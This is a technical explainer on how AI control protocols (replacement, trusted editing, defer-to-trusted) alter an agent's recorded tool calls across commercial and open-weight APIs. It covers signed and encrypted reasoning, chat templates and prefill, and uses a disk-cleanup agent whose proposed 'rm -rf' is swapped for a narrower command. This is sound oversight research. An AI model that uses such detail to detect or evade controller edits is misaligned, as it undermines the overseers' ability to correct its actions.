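# Replacing an AI agent's actions in its own history through a commercial API

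## Replacing an agent's action, and how an API records what it did

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. The model writes a request to run a command or open a file, a separate program carries it out and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing its next request. People use agents to write code, run servers and search the web. An agent can do damage, for example by deleting files that somebody needed, so some operators place another program, called the controller, between the model and its tools. The controller can let a request through, block it or change it.

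When a controller blocks an agent's action, the history accurately shows what happened. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how the company's toolkit for building agents handles this. The model receives a rejection message in place of a result and typically tries another approach. In replacement, the controller instead runs a safer action and lets the model continue as though it had chosen that action itself. In rewriting, also known as trusted editing, a less capable but trusted model alters the proposed action, and the altered version enters the history. In handover, or defer-to-trusted, the controller discards the proposed action and a trusted model writes a new one.

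Both methods give the agent's model a false account of its own past. The model usually runs on a company's servers, and outsiders can use it only through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests those servers accept from other people's programs. An outsider can therefore replace an action only to the extent that the API accepts the altered account as history.

### The agent loop

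Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request and a set of instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something such as a shell command. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message to the user with no further tool calls.

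In Anthropic's worked example of a short run, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Larger jobs can require dozens of successive tool calls. An agent's trajectory is the full, ordered record of a run's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results.

The model retains nothing between queries, so its only information about its earlier steps is in the new prompt. Bolin points out that each new prompt in Codex repeats the previous one exactly and adds the latest items at the end. If a controller changes one of those items, the model receives only the changed version of that moment in the run.

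Recent models also reason in writing before they act. The API returns this reasoning separately from the answer, in what Anthropic calls a thinking block and OpenAI a reasoning item. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, any readable text in the block is a summary of the reasoning written by a different model, and the newest Claude models return no text by default. The client must still send the block back with the tool's result. Anthropic says this is because Claude pauses its response when it calls a tool and continues the same response once the result arrives. On this account, the reasoning, the call, the result and the reasoning that follows form one continuous text, and a controller that replaces the call alters the middle of it.

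### A substituted command

Take an agent whose job is to free space on a server's disk. It proposes to delete an application's whole log directory and then print how full the disk is:

`rm -rf /var/log/app; df /var`

The controller substitutes a command that deletes only the compressed old logs, whose filenames end in `.gz`. It runs that command and sends the model the following three messages, written in simplified JSON, the text format these APIs use. The messages loosely follow the exchange in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*.

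```json
[
  {"role": "user",
   "content": "The disk is 97% full. Free some space."},

  {"role": "assistant",
   "content": [
     {"type": "reasoning",
      "text": "Logs fill most of it. I'll remove the whole log directory.",
      "signature": "Xk3v..."},
     {"type": "tool_call",
      "id": "call_1",
      "command": "rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var"}]},

  {"role": "tool",
   "content": [
     {"type": "tool_result",
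      "id": "call_1",
      "output": "/var is 88% full"}]}
]
```

The reasoning appears here in plain words so that readers can follow it. A commercial API would typically return it as an opaque string, perhaps with a summary. The `id` matches the result to its call, and the controller does not change the `id`.

Some notation makes the problem easier to state. Write *h* for the history before step *t*, *r* for the model's hidden reasoning at that step and *u* for the call it proposes. If nobody interferes, the tool returns a result *o* and the model continues from (*h*, *r*, *u*, *o*). When the controller puts *u′* in place of *u*, and *o′* is the result of running *u′*, the model *M* draws its next step from a different distribution:

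next step ~ *M*( · | *h*, *r*, *u′*, *o′* )

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, *h* ends with the user's request, *r* is the sentence about removing the whole directory, *u′* is the command that deletes the `.gz` files, and *o′* is the report that the disk is 88% full.

Replacing *u* with *u′* creates a mismatch with *r*, the reasoning that the model wrote first and that led it to *u*. Anthropic describes thinking blocks as holding the step-by-step reasoning "that led to the tool requests", so the edited record contains an argument for one action followed by a different action. In the disk example, the history shows the agent deciding to remove a directory and then removing a few archives, with no explanation for the change. The server may accept all three messages without an error, but the model still receives a history that contradicts itself.

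The strength of the contradiction depends on what *r* contained. If the model had reasoned only that old logs were taking up space, *u′* would follow from that about as well as *u* does. One could measure the contradiction by *M*(*u′* | *h*, *r*), the probability that the model would have written the substitute call after that reasoning. If this probability is tiny, the controller has put a call in the model's history that the model would almost never have written. But a controller that receives only a summary of *r*, or nothing, is mostly guessing at this probability.

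Several recent Claude models can write a progress update between tool calls, a short note about what they have just found and what they are about to do. The API returns this note as a separate thinking block immediately before the call it introduces. This complicates replacing a call, because the replacement would follow a note describing the original.

The distinction between the action an agent chose and the action that took place is older than these APIs. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added it to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from reward. In that model, an agent in state *s* picks action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*), where π is its policy. They added a function *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that *a* is the action that actually happens. Without interference,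 *P*<sub>A</sub> equals π.

Langlois and Everitt found that the effect of such changes on learning depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning, a common method, learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever altered an action. Methods that search for the highest total reward can favour policies that avoid or defeat the alterations. For a third method, Sarsa, they had to decide whether the learning rule should use the action the policy chose or the one that was executed, and the two versions behave differently. A controller makes much the same choice when it decides which call to leave in the history.

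The parallel is limited because a Markov decision process has nothing that corresponds to *r*. The next state depends on the current state and the executed action, so if somebody changes an agent's action, the agent just ends up in a new state. A language-model agent also gets back the reasoning it wrote for its original action.

### Where the edit falls

The three JSON messages show an edit at the last step, where the controller changes the newest call before the model has continued from it. Only the result of *u′* follows it in the record, so anything that contradicts *u′* must be in *r* or in something earlier, such as a plan the agent announced at the start.

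A retroactive edit changes a call that the model has already followed with further steps. Suppose the original deletion ran, and the agent then reasoned that the application would need somewhere to write its logs and ran `mkdir /var/log/app`. If the controller then replaces the first command with the `.gz` version, the record shows the agent recreating a directory that it never deleted. The record also doesn't match the disk, because the old logs are gone. The controller could remove the later steps and restore the machine from a snapshot, but it would then be editing the last step of an earlier copy of the run.

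Retroactive edits also cost more. Providers save computation by reusing work from earlier requests, but Bolin explains that they can do this only for the opening part of a request (the prefix) that exactly matches an earlier one. A client that changes an early call therefore pays to process the rest of the trajectory again. Some APIs can also reject such edits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error when a client changes an earlier message and then sends back a thinking block from a later turn.

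In an execution-only edit, the controller runs *u′* but leaves *u* in the history, so the model continues from (*h*, *r*, *u*, *o′*). This is the easiest of these edits to make because the controller needs control over only the tool, not the record. Agent toolkits such as Anthropic's let developers modify a call before it runs. The reasoning and the call in the history agree, but the result doesn't fit them. The disk agent reads that it removed the whole log directory but that usage fell only from 97% to 88%. It might attribute this to large files elsewhere, until it lists `/var/log` and finds `app` still there.

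An edit is consistent when the call shown in the history and the action that was executed are both *u′*, the recorded result is the true output *o′*, and any reasoning left in the history does not commit the model to a different action. The controller can meet the last condition by removing *r* or by replacing it with reasoning that leads to *u′*. Sometimes *r* can stay because it is vague enough to fit both the original command and *u′*.

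Suppose deleting the whole directory would have brought disk usage down to 61%. The versions of the example then compare as follows.

| Edit | Call in the history | Command that ran | Result in the history | What disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step, reasoning kept | `.gz` files only | `.gz` files only | 88% full | The reasoning, which settles on the whole directory |
| Retroactive, later steps kept | `.gz` files only | Whole directory | 61% full, or an invented figure | The reasoning, the later `mkdir` and the disk itself |
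| Execution-only | Whole directory | `.gz` files only | 88% full | The call, against the result and the disk |
| Consistent | `.gz` files only | `.gz` files only | 88% full | Nothing |

Rewriting changes the call but keeps the reasoning that led to the original, unless the controller does something more. Handover discards the whole proposed step, including *r*, so none of the original reasoning is left to contradict the new call. The trusted model may have its own reasoning, but an API that accepts reasoning blocks only from the provider's models won't accept it, and the step then enters the history as a call without reasoning.

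A consistent record doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. The model might continue normally from a contradictory history, or have trouble continuing from a consistent one, for example because the trusted model writes shell commands in a style the agent never uses.

### Who keeps the history

A stateless API stores no conversation between requests, so the client sends the entire history each time. Anthropic's main interface, the Messages API, works this way by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write them themselves. A controller on this channel can change a line of the history before the request is sent.

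Resending the whole conversation with each request is wasteful. Bolin concedes that the data Codex sends over a conversation grows with the square of its length. A stateful API avoids this by storing the conversation on the provider's servers, so the client sends only an identifier and whatever is new. OpenAI lets a client name the previous response, which the company keeps for 30 days by default, or attach a request to a stored conversation, which has no 30-day limit. Google recommends its Interactions API for new projects. Unless the developer opts out, that API stores each interaction for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. Anthropic added a beta version of stored conversations in November 2026, and these expire five minutes after the last request.

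With server-side state, the provider's copy of the conversation already contains *u* by the time the controller receives the proposed call. The controller can still decide what to run and what result to report, so by default it makes an execution-only edit. To record *u′* instead, it has to abandon the stored conversation and send a full history of its own, unless the provider offers a way to alter what it has stored.

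All three companies still let clients send the full history. OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, did so as of January 2026. According to Bolin, it did not use the stored-response feature, mainly to keep every request stateless and to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. Even when the client sends the full history, it can't read all of it, because each reasoning item that Codex sends back contains a string that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

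### Signing and encrypting

Providers protect hidden reasoning with signatures and encryption, which are easy to confuse. A signature proves who wrote a text and that nobody has changed it since, while encryption hides the text from anyone without the key. IEEE's *Message authentication* also separates the two, listing integrity and origin as the goals of authentication and treating secrecy separately.

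A common tool for the first job is the *message authentication code (MAC)*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a checksum that uses a secret key to detect both accidental and deliberate changes. A provider could compute a MAC over the model's reasoning and return both to the client. When the client sends them back, the provider computes the MAC again, and if anyone has altered the reasoning, the values no longer match. Strictly speaking, a digital signature uses a pair of keys, so that others can check it without being able to forge it, but a provider that only needs to recognise its own output can use one secret key.

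If the provider signed the disk agent's *r* but left it readable, the controller could see that the sentence about removing the whole log directory clashes with the new command. It could not reword the sentence, because the check would fail. If the provider encrypted *r* instead, the controller could not tell whether there was a clash, and it could only send the block back or, if the API allows it, leave the block out.

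The companies' terms do not clearly separate signing from encryption. Anthropic's `signature` field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and the API also uses the field to verify that Claude produced the block. Google's *Thought signatures* defines a thought signature as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. OpenAI calls its field `encrypted_content`. In this looser usage, a signature is any opaque token that the API returns with a response and uses to verify or restore hidden reasoning when the client sends the token back.

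Whether someone can replace an action undetected depends on how much of the trajectory the token covers. If it covers only *r*, the call next to it can still be changed. If the provider computed it over both *r* and *u*, the check fails when *u′* replaces *u*. If it covers *r* and everything before it, an edit at the last step would pass, but a retroactive edit would fail because the altered call comes before a later reasoning block, whose token covers it. In the JSON above, the string `Xk3v...` is in the same message as a command the model never wrote. A server can detect the swap from that string only if the provider included the original command when computing it.

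## Plain-text histories: open-weight models and Chat Completions

Controllers have the most freedom over models that operators run themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. The operator's own software builds everything the model reads, and the history, including the reasoning, is ordinary text that a controller can change. Several of these developers also sell access through their own APIs, which add a few rules. OpenAI's Chat Completions, an older interface that many companies have copied, also takes plain-text histories but has no place in them for the model's earlier reasoning.

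### From messages to tokens

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, explains how software turns a list of messages into such a sequence. Each chat model comes with a chat template, a set of formatting rules that writes out the messages in order and puts control tokens around them. Control tokens are reserved markers that might, for example, open the user's turn or the assistant's. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they started from the same base model, and either would perform much worse with the wrong set.

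The sequence usually ends with the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead.

The token sequence does not record who wrote the text. When the model produces a command, the serving software converts the tokens to text and the client stores that text in an assistant message. At the next request, the template converts the message back into tokens and places them after the assistant marker. If the controller types a different command into that message, the template converts and places it in the same way. The marker shows only that the client labelled the text as the assistant's, so a self-hosted model cannot verify who wrote it and can at most detect that the text differs from its own.

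### The disk example as tokens

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the exact format of its V4 models. In DeepSeek's encoding guide, a tool call is a block of tags around the tool's name and its parameters, and a tool's output goes inside a user turn, between tags that mark it as a result. The disk-cleaning run from the previous section would become this sequence:

| Tokens, in order | Who supplies them in an unedited run | What the controller changes |
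|---|---|---|
| Start marker, instructions, tool definitions | Client and template | Nothing |
| User marker, the request to free some space | Client and template | Nothing |
| Assistant marker, marker that opens the reasoning | Template | Nothing |
| The sentence about removing the whole log directory | Model | Optionally, the sentence |
| Marker that closes the reasoning | Model | Nothing |
| Tool-call tags around the tool's name and the command | Model | The command, to `rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var` |
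| End-of-turn marker | Model | Nothing |
| User marker, result tags around "/var is 88% full" | Client and template | Nothing, since this is the true output |
| Assistant marker, marker that opens the reasoning | Template | Nothing; the model continues from here |

The edited sequence matches the original up to and including `rm`, so a server can reuse saved work only for that part. It must reprocess the rest, including the `; df /var` that ends both commands, because a model's internal representation of a token depends on all the tokens before it.

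If the controller changes only the command, the new command won't match the old reasoning. On a self-hosted model, the controller can also rewrite the reasoning, for example to "Logs fill most of it. The compressed old ones can go." The reasoning is plain text between two markers, so the server processes the new text the same way as the old.

The operator can also measure how badly a replacement fits, by calculating the probability *M*(*u′* | *h*, *r*) from the previous section. Someone who runs the model can feed it the edited sequence and read off the probability of each token in the call. If those tokens are *u′*<sub>1</sub> to *u′*<sub>n</sub>, then

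log *M*(*u′* | *h*, *r*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> log *M*(*u′*<sub>i</sub> | *h*, *r*, *u′*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u′*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Long commands get low probabilities even when they are natural, so it is more useful to compare the substitute's probability with that of the original call. Suppose both commands have twelve tokens and the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, except for the one where the substitute drops the `-rf` flag, which gets 0.001. The substitute is then 800 times less likely than the original. If the rewritten sentence about compressed logs raises that token's probability to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.6. A controller could try several versions of the reasoning and keep the one that makes the safe command look most natural.

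### What happens to earlier reasoning

A contradiction between the reasoning and the call lasts only as long as the template keeps the reasoning. Many templates remove it in ordinary conversation. DeepSeek's V4 encoder, for instance, drops the reasoning from every assistant turn before the latest user message, but keeps all of it when the request defines tools. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that an agent on a long task can build on its earlier thinking, while a chat without tools benefits from a shorter context.

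Other developers have also moved towards keeping earlier reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Use Thinking Models* says that its Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro models always retain it. According to Z.ai's *Thinking Mode*, retention is the default everywhere from GLM-5.4 on; for earlier models, the standard API discarded reasoning unless the developer asked otherwise. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has a retention setting, which is on by default according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a copy of the model's description. Alibaba released the weights of a newer model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

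This trend makes a controller's job harder. Older templates would drop a sentence about removing the whole directory when the user next wrote something, but newer ones keep it in the prompt for the rest of the run. A controller that edits only the call therefore leaves a lasting contradiction between that sentence and the call.

The companies' official APIs return the reasoning as readable text, in a field called `reasoning_content`, and the client is supposed to send it back. DeepSeek's *思考模式* ("Thinking mode") states the strictest rule. If a request includes tool definitions, the client must return the reasoning from all earlier turns, even those in which the model called no tool, or the API responds with error 400, the standard code for a malformed request. Xiaomi's API returns the same error for its MiMo models when reasoning is missing from a history that contains tool calls. Xiaomi's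 *[Important Notice]Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* says the omission would leave the model with an incomplete context.

These rules require the client to return the reasoning, but they don't check its wording. *Missing `reasoning_content` field*, a developer's post on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, shows DeepSeek rejecting a request because an assistant message containing a tool call lacks that field. ClawHub's *DeepSeek V4 Reasoning Bug* records a user's tests of what the server would accept. The server returned an error when the user left the field out or moved the reasoning into the message's ordinary text, but it accepted an empty string in the right field. This is one user's account of V4 Pro, but it fits the wording of the error, and a server that accepts an empty string can hardly be comparing the field with what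 the model originally wrote.

Z.ai tells developers not to edit or reorder the reasoning. It warns that doing so worsens performance and reduces the savings from reused computation, but it doesn't mention refusing the request. Moonshot asks developers to send back the complete assistant message "as-is". A controller that rewrites reasoning on these services violates the instructions, but the instructions don't describe a signature that would expose the change.

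Handover is easier here than on an API that accepts only its own model's reasoning, because the controller can put the trusted model's reasoning in the `reasoning_content` field. If the trusted model has no reasoning, DeepSeek's rule still requires the controller to supply the field.

Some histories cause no error but are changed before they reach the model. DeepSeek's API ignores `reasoning_content` when the request has no tool definitions, so an operator who describes the tools only in the instructions, and not in the API's tools parameter, would find that edits to earlier reasoning had no effect. When retention is on, Qwen's template inserts an empty reasoning block into earlier assistant turns that came without one, according to Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that the template for Qwen3, an earlier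 generation, used an empty block to make the model answer without reasoning. Qwen may therefore treat a trusted model's step with no reasoning attached as a step it took itself without reasoning.

Moving a run between a company's API and a private server can also change the prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's current smaller model, comes without a standard template file, so vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* uses an encoder built into vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. This encoder writes the requested amount of reasoning into the prompt as a number. The setting `high` means 75 on DeepSeek's API and 50 under vLLM, so an evaluator who edits a run on one and continues it on the other at that setting changes this number as well as the agent's command.

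### Starting the model's next reply

With a prefill, the client supplies the first words of the reply and the model writes the rest, whereas the methods so far change a step after the model has finished it. On a self-hosted model, this only requires leaving off the marker that ends the turn. Hugging Face's software has a setting for this, which can apply to either the visible answer or the reasoning. The template leaves the reasoning block open if the client prefills the reasoning, but closes it before a prefilled answer, so the model can't add to the reasoning in that case.

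The second option is between rewriting and handover. A controller could discard the disk agent's proposal, start the reasoning with "Only the compressed old logs should go", and let the agent's own model complete the reasoning and write the command. The result would be in the model's own style and would probably follow from the reasoning above it. But the model might still decide to delete the directory, so the controller would have to check the new command as well.

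Official support for this is patchier than support for editing old messages:

- Moonshot offers a "partial" mode, in which the client marks the last assistant message as unfinished. In Moonshot AI's *Use Partial Mode Feature of Kimi API*, the company tells developers to send the previous reasoning along with the opening words.
- Alibaba Cloud has a similar option and demonstrates it with Qwen3 Coder Plus, a model for programming.
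- DeepSeek introduced the feature in 2024 as a beta with a separate web address, described in DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*. It was apparently still separate in September 2026, when pkg.go.dev (2026), a directory of software for the Go language, listed a DeepSeek client that did not accept it in ordinary chat requests.

Published code doesn't always match the API. On the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a user pointed out that the released encoder has no partial mode. It treats a final assistant message as finished and opens a new, blank one. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline instead assumes that a final assistant message is a prefill for the model to continue. An operator who notices the difference can modify either program.

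### Chat Completions

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface made this list of messages a common format. The interface is stateless, and its messages resemble the simplified JSON in the previous section. The client can write any of them itself, including calls the model never made, so it can replace the disk agent's command by changing one string before the next request.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all accept requests in this format, but the `reasoning_content` field is an addition to it. Moonshot warns developers that OpenAI's library doesn't define the field, so they have to access it indirectly. NVIDIA's *Request response from the model*, a reference page for a hosted copy of Kimi K3, lists earlier reasoning as an optional part of a message.

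OpenAI's version of Chat Completions has no equivalent. This caused problems for the Chinese company MiniMax when it released its M2 model, which relies on its earlier reasoning. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, MiniMax said users' applications often failed to preserve that reasoning, and it blamed Chat Completions for having no way to pass reasoning back. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, the documentation of a program that translates between providers' formats, similarly warns that clients built for OpenAI's format are not fully compatible with Claude when it reasons and uses tools.

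An OpenAI model behind this interface therefore reasons, makes a call and loses the reasoning before it sees the result. After an edit at the last step, it continues from

next step ~ *M*( · | *h*, *u′*, *o′* )

where *h* contains no reasoning from earlier steps either. The term *r* has dropped out, and with it the main source of contradiction. In the disk example, the request, the substituted command and its result fit together, so the edit is consistent without any further work. A retroactive edit is just as easy to submit, although the later steps may still refer to the action that the controller removed.

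The agent loses its earlier reasoning at every step, whether or not anyone edits its actions. If it planned to clear the logs first and the package cache second, it must reconstruct that plan at the next request from its calls and their results. MiniMax credits carried-over reasoning with better planning, self-correction and reliability on long tasks. A developer can recover part of the benefit by having the model write its plan in the visible text of each message. That text returns with the next request, so a controller that replaces a call would have to check it for the same contradictions it looks for in *r*.

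An evaluator can still fairly compare edited and unedited runs on Chat Completions, since both lack the model's earlier reasoning. But the results apply to an agent that remembers less than the same model does on OpenAI's newer interface, which carries reasoning forward in encrypted form.

### Identifiers and pairing

A history that anyone may write must still be well formed. An identifier links each result to its call but encodes nothing about the command, so a controller that rewrites a call can keep the original identifier, as in the disk example. In a handover, the controller can invent a new identifier, provided that the call and the result both use it.

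Each call also needs a result. DeepSeek's sample code adds one tool message for each call in a reply, and OpenAI's server normally rejects a history in which a call has no result. Suppose the disk agent makes two calls in one message, one to delete the log directory and one to list the largest files in `/home`. To remove the deletion from the history, a controller must remove both the call and its result. If it splits the deletion into two smaller commands, it needs two calls, two identifiers and two results.

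A mistake in the identifiers can go unnoticed. DeepSeek's encoder sorts the results into the order of the calls and then writes them into the prompt without identifiers, so the model can match each output to its command only by position. If a controller attaches the listing of `/home` to the deletion's identifier and the disk report to the other call's identifier, the history is still valid in form, but the model reads a list of large files as the outcome of its `rm` command.

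## Anthropic's signed thinking blocks

A controller working with an open-weight model can replace a command and also rewrite the reasoning that led to it. With Anthropic's Claude models, it can probably still replace the command, but it can't rewrite the reasoning, so the substitute comes right after Claude's argument for the original. The controller can remove that argument, though doing so has drawbacks. Older Claude models also allow other ways around the conflict that the newest ones don't.

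### Inside a thinking block

A thinking block has a `thinking` field for readable text as well as the `signature` field, which holds the encrypted reasoning. The `display` setting determines whether the `thinking` field contains a summary (`summarized`) or is empty (`omitted`). The default is `omitted` on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and no setting returns the reasoning itself in readable form.

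When the client sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature to recover the reasoning *r* and puts it into the prompt. The server ignores any text in the `thinking` field. If a controller wrote "The compressed old logs can go" into an empty `thinking` field, the disk agent would still read its original sentence about removing the whole log directory.

The evidence on editing a summary is mixed. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says that edited thinking text causes an error, but Classmethod's *Tracking Down "No Response from the 10th Call"* (2026) reports a test in which it did not. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud-services company, was investigating a faulty chat assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. It replaced one block's readable text with a completely different sentence and kept the signature, and the server accepted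 the request. The server also accepted two blocks whose signatures Classmethod had swapped, but it refused a forged signature. These results call for some caution because Classmethod says it began these tests with two adjacent reasoning blocks, an arrangement that the server had refused in an earlier test.

Even if the server accepts a reworded summary, the new words presumably never reach the model. This would be a problem for the repair Classmethod recommends for adjacent blocks, which is to merge their text under one of the two signatures. Classmethod expects the merged block to preserve the model's reasoning, but if the server recovers the reasoning from the signature, the model would lose the part that belongs to the discarded signature, without any error.

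Anthropic sometimes redacts part of Claude's reasoning for safety. The API then returns a `redacted_thinking` block, which has an encrypted `data` field and no readable text. The client must send this block back too. Code that keeps only `thinking` blocks silently drops the redacted ones, which can make the next request fail.

A controller could ask the agent to write its reasoning in the visible reply, where the client could read and edit it. Anthropic warns that six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, might refuse such requests, and the API labels these refusals `reasoning_extraction`. The controller therefore has at best a summary of the reasoning when it checks whether a safer command fits.

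### What the client must send back

Anthropic counts everything from a user's message to Claude's final answer as one assistant turn, however many tools Claude calls. If the disk agent runs twenty commands after being asked to free some space, all twenty belong to the same turn. During a turn with tool calls, the client is supposed to return every thinking block unmodified and in order. Outside tool use, it can omit the thinking from earlier turns, but not a block that lies between two it keeps.

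The API enforces part of this rule on the newest assistant message. If the client edits or rearranges consecutive thinking blocks, or drops only some of them, the server returns a 400 error with the explanation that thinking blocks "in the latest assistant message cannot be modified".

In *Extended thinking with tool use*, an Anthropic tutorial since updated for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Albert (2025) notes that the API accepts a turn with all its thinking blocks left out, although Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning. When Albert changed the last four characters of a signature, the server rejected the request. So a controller can return the reasoning intact or leave it out, but it can't substitute its own.

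Older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 use a manual thinking mode with an extra rule that the latest assistant turn must start with a thinking block if thinking is on. Since a turn covers the whole run of tool calls, this should restrict a controller mainly at the first step after a user's message. Newer models use an adaptive mode, in which Claude decides on each request whether to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says this mode drops the extra rule and accepts histories assembled from mixed sources.

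Deleting a call can cause more trouble than replacing it. Classmethod's chat assistant removed tool calls from its stored history before each request, and this usually worked. But when a call failed, Claude sometimes thought again and retried without writing any text in between. Removing the failed call then left two thinking blocks side by side, and the server rejected the request. Classmethod found that this happened even when the blocks were in an older assistant message, so every later request in that chat failed too. Users' chats stopped responding after about ten questions. A controller that deletes the disk agent's `rm` step should therefore also delete the thinking block that came with it.

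Anthropic says the API might also, without returning an error, strip thinking blocks that would make a turn's structure invalid, or turn thinking off for a request whose history is incompatible with it. The company suggests checking whether the response contains thinking blocks. In adaptive mode, their absence is weak evidence that thinking was turned off, because Claude can also skip thinking when a step is easy. An evaluator could also compare input-token counts, since Anthropic bills for thinking blocks sent back to the API only if it shows them to Claude.

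### The disk example on Claude

In Anthropic's format, the assistant message from the disk example would look like this after the controller has replaced the command:

```json
{"role": "assistant",
 "content": [
   {"type": "thinking",
    "thinking": "",
    "signature": "Xk3v..."},
   {"type": "tool_use",
    "id": "toolu_01",
    "name": "bash",
    "input": {"command": "rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var"}}]}
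```

The thinking block comes first and is exactly as the API returned it. Only the command in the second block is new.

In its documentation, Anthropic tells clients to return the whole assistant turn as they received it. It also attributes the "cannot be modified" error to assistant messages that differ from the original, including messages that the client's code has rebuilt. Read literally, this explanation would cover a message with a changed command.

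The server probably accepts the change anyway. The error and the rule behind it concern thinking blocks, which this edit leaves alone. The signature also seems to arrive too early to cover the command. When the API streams a response, it sends a thinking block's signature just before closing that block, and the tool call starts afterwards, so the client would have `Xk3v...` before Claude had written the command. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that recent models tie a thinking block to what came before it, and the command comes after the block.

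Classmethod's tests offer some support, since Sonnet 4.6 accepted a history with all the tool calls missing, as long as no thinking blocks had become adjacent. But neither Classmethod nor Albert tested a changed command, and one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has blamed the "cannot be modified" error on a program that rewrites tool calls, without isolating the cause. An operator should test such a change on the exact model before relying on it.

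If the server accepts the message, Claude continues from

next step ~ *M*( · | *h*, *r*, *u′*, *o′* )

where *r* is the complete original reasoning, including anything that a summary left out. Claude reads that it will remove the whole log directory, then sees a command that deletes only the `.gz` files. If the controller drops the thinking block, *r* disappears from the formula and the edit is consistent, but Claude also loses whatever else it worked out at that step. It might have noted, for example, that the package cache should go next.

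The main options at the last step are as follows.

| Change to the returned message | Server's response | What Claude reads |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to an empty `thinking` field | Accepts the request and ignores the text | Original reasoning |
| Summary reworded, signature kept | Error according to Anthropic; accepted in Classmethod's test | Probably the original reasoning, if accepted |
| Signature altered | Error | Nothing |
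| One of two adjacent thinking blocks dropped | Error | Nothing |
| All thinking blocks dropped | Accepted in adaptive mode | The call without its reasoning |
| Only the command replaced | Probably accepted | Original reasoning, then the new command |

Handover is simpler because the original thinking block is removed along with the discarded step. According to Anthropic, a turn from another provider's model can be added to the end of the history as text and tool calls without invalidating Claude's earlier thinking blocks. If the trusted model is an older Claude model, the agent's model may be able to read the trusted model's thinking block. The trusted step would then come with reasoning that leads to it, which a rewritten step on Claude can't have.

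### Notes that announce the next call

Seven recent Claude models can write progress notes before a tool call. Each note is a thinking block with its own signature, so a controller has another signed block to deal with.

Earlier models put the same kind of narration in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists this difference among the changes for developers moving from Claude Opus 5. A controller that replaces the disk agent's command on Opus 5 can also reword a sentence such as "I'll delete the log directory now," but on Fable 5.2 that sentence would be in the encrypted part of a thinking block.

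If *n* is the note, Claude continues from

next step ~ *M*( · | *h*, *r*, *n*, *u′*, *o′* )

The note can make a replacement look stranger than the reasoning alone would. The reasoning may be vague enough to fit either command, but a note such as "Deleting /var/log/app to free the space" fits only the original, and Claude reads it immediately before the substitute.

The controller can't remove just the note when a reasoning block comes directly before it, because that would drop one of two consecutive thinking blocks. It has to remove both and lose reasoning that might not have conflicted with the new command. If the note is the only thinking block at that step, the controller can probably remove it without losing anything else.

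Notes can also help a controller decide whether to intervene. A beta `display` setting called `updates` returns readable text for the notes while keeping the reasoning hidden. The controller could then see that the agent has announced a deletion of the whole directory and conclude that a narrower command would clash with it. But the readable text is itself a summary, usually a sentence or two, and when the client returns the block, Claude gets the full note. Claude can also skip notes, and it writes fewer of them at higher effort and in long chains of calls. (Effort is a setting for how much work Claude puts into a response.)

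### How long the original reasoning stays

According to Anthropic, these models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default: Opus from version 4.5 on, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku from 5.5, and every Fable and Mythos model. With older models, the server strips that reasoning once the user sends a message that isn't a tool result.

This difference takes effect only when the user writes again. An agent that runs twenty commands after one user message is still in its first turn, so even Haiku 4.5 keeps the reasoning behind a replaced command until the run ends. After the next user message, Haiku 4.5's context keeps only the substituted command and its result, while Fable 5.2's also keeps the original argument for deleting the whole directory.

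Developers can override the default in either direction with the context-editing option `clear_thinking_20251015`. On a newer model, a controller could use it to have the server discard older reasoning. That would limit how long a contradiction lasts, but Claude would also lose reasoning unrelated to the edit.

### Running without thinking

The simplest way to keep the substitute command from conflicting with the agent's reasoning is for the operator to turn thinking off before the run starts. The disk agent then proposes its command without a reasoning block, so the substitute can contradict only the visible text.

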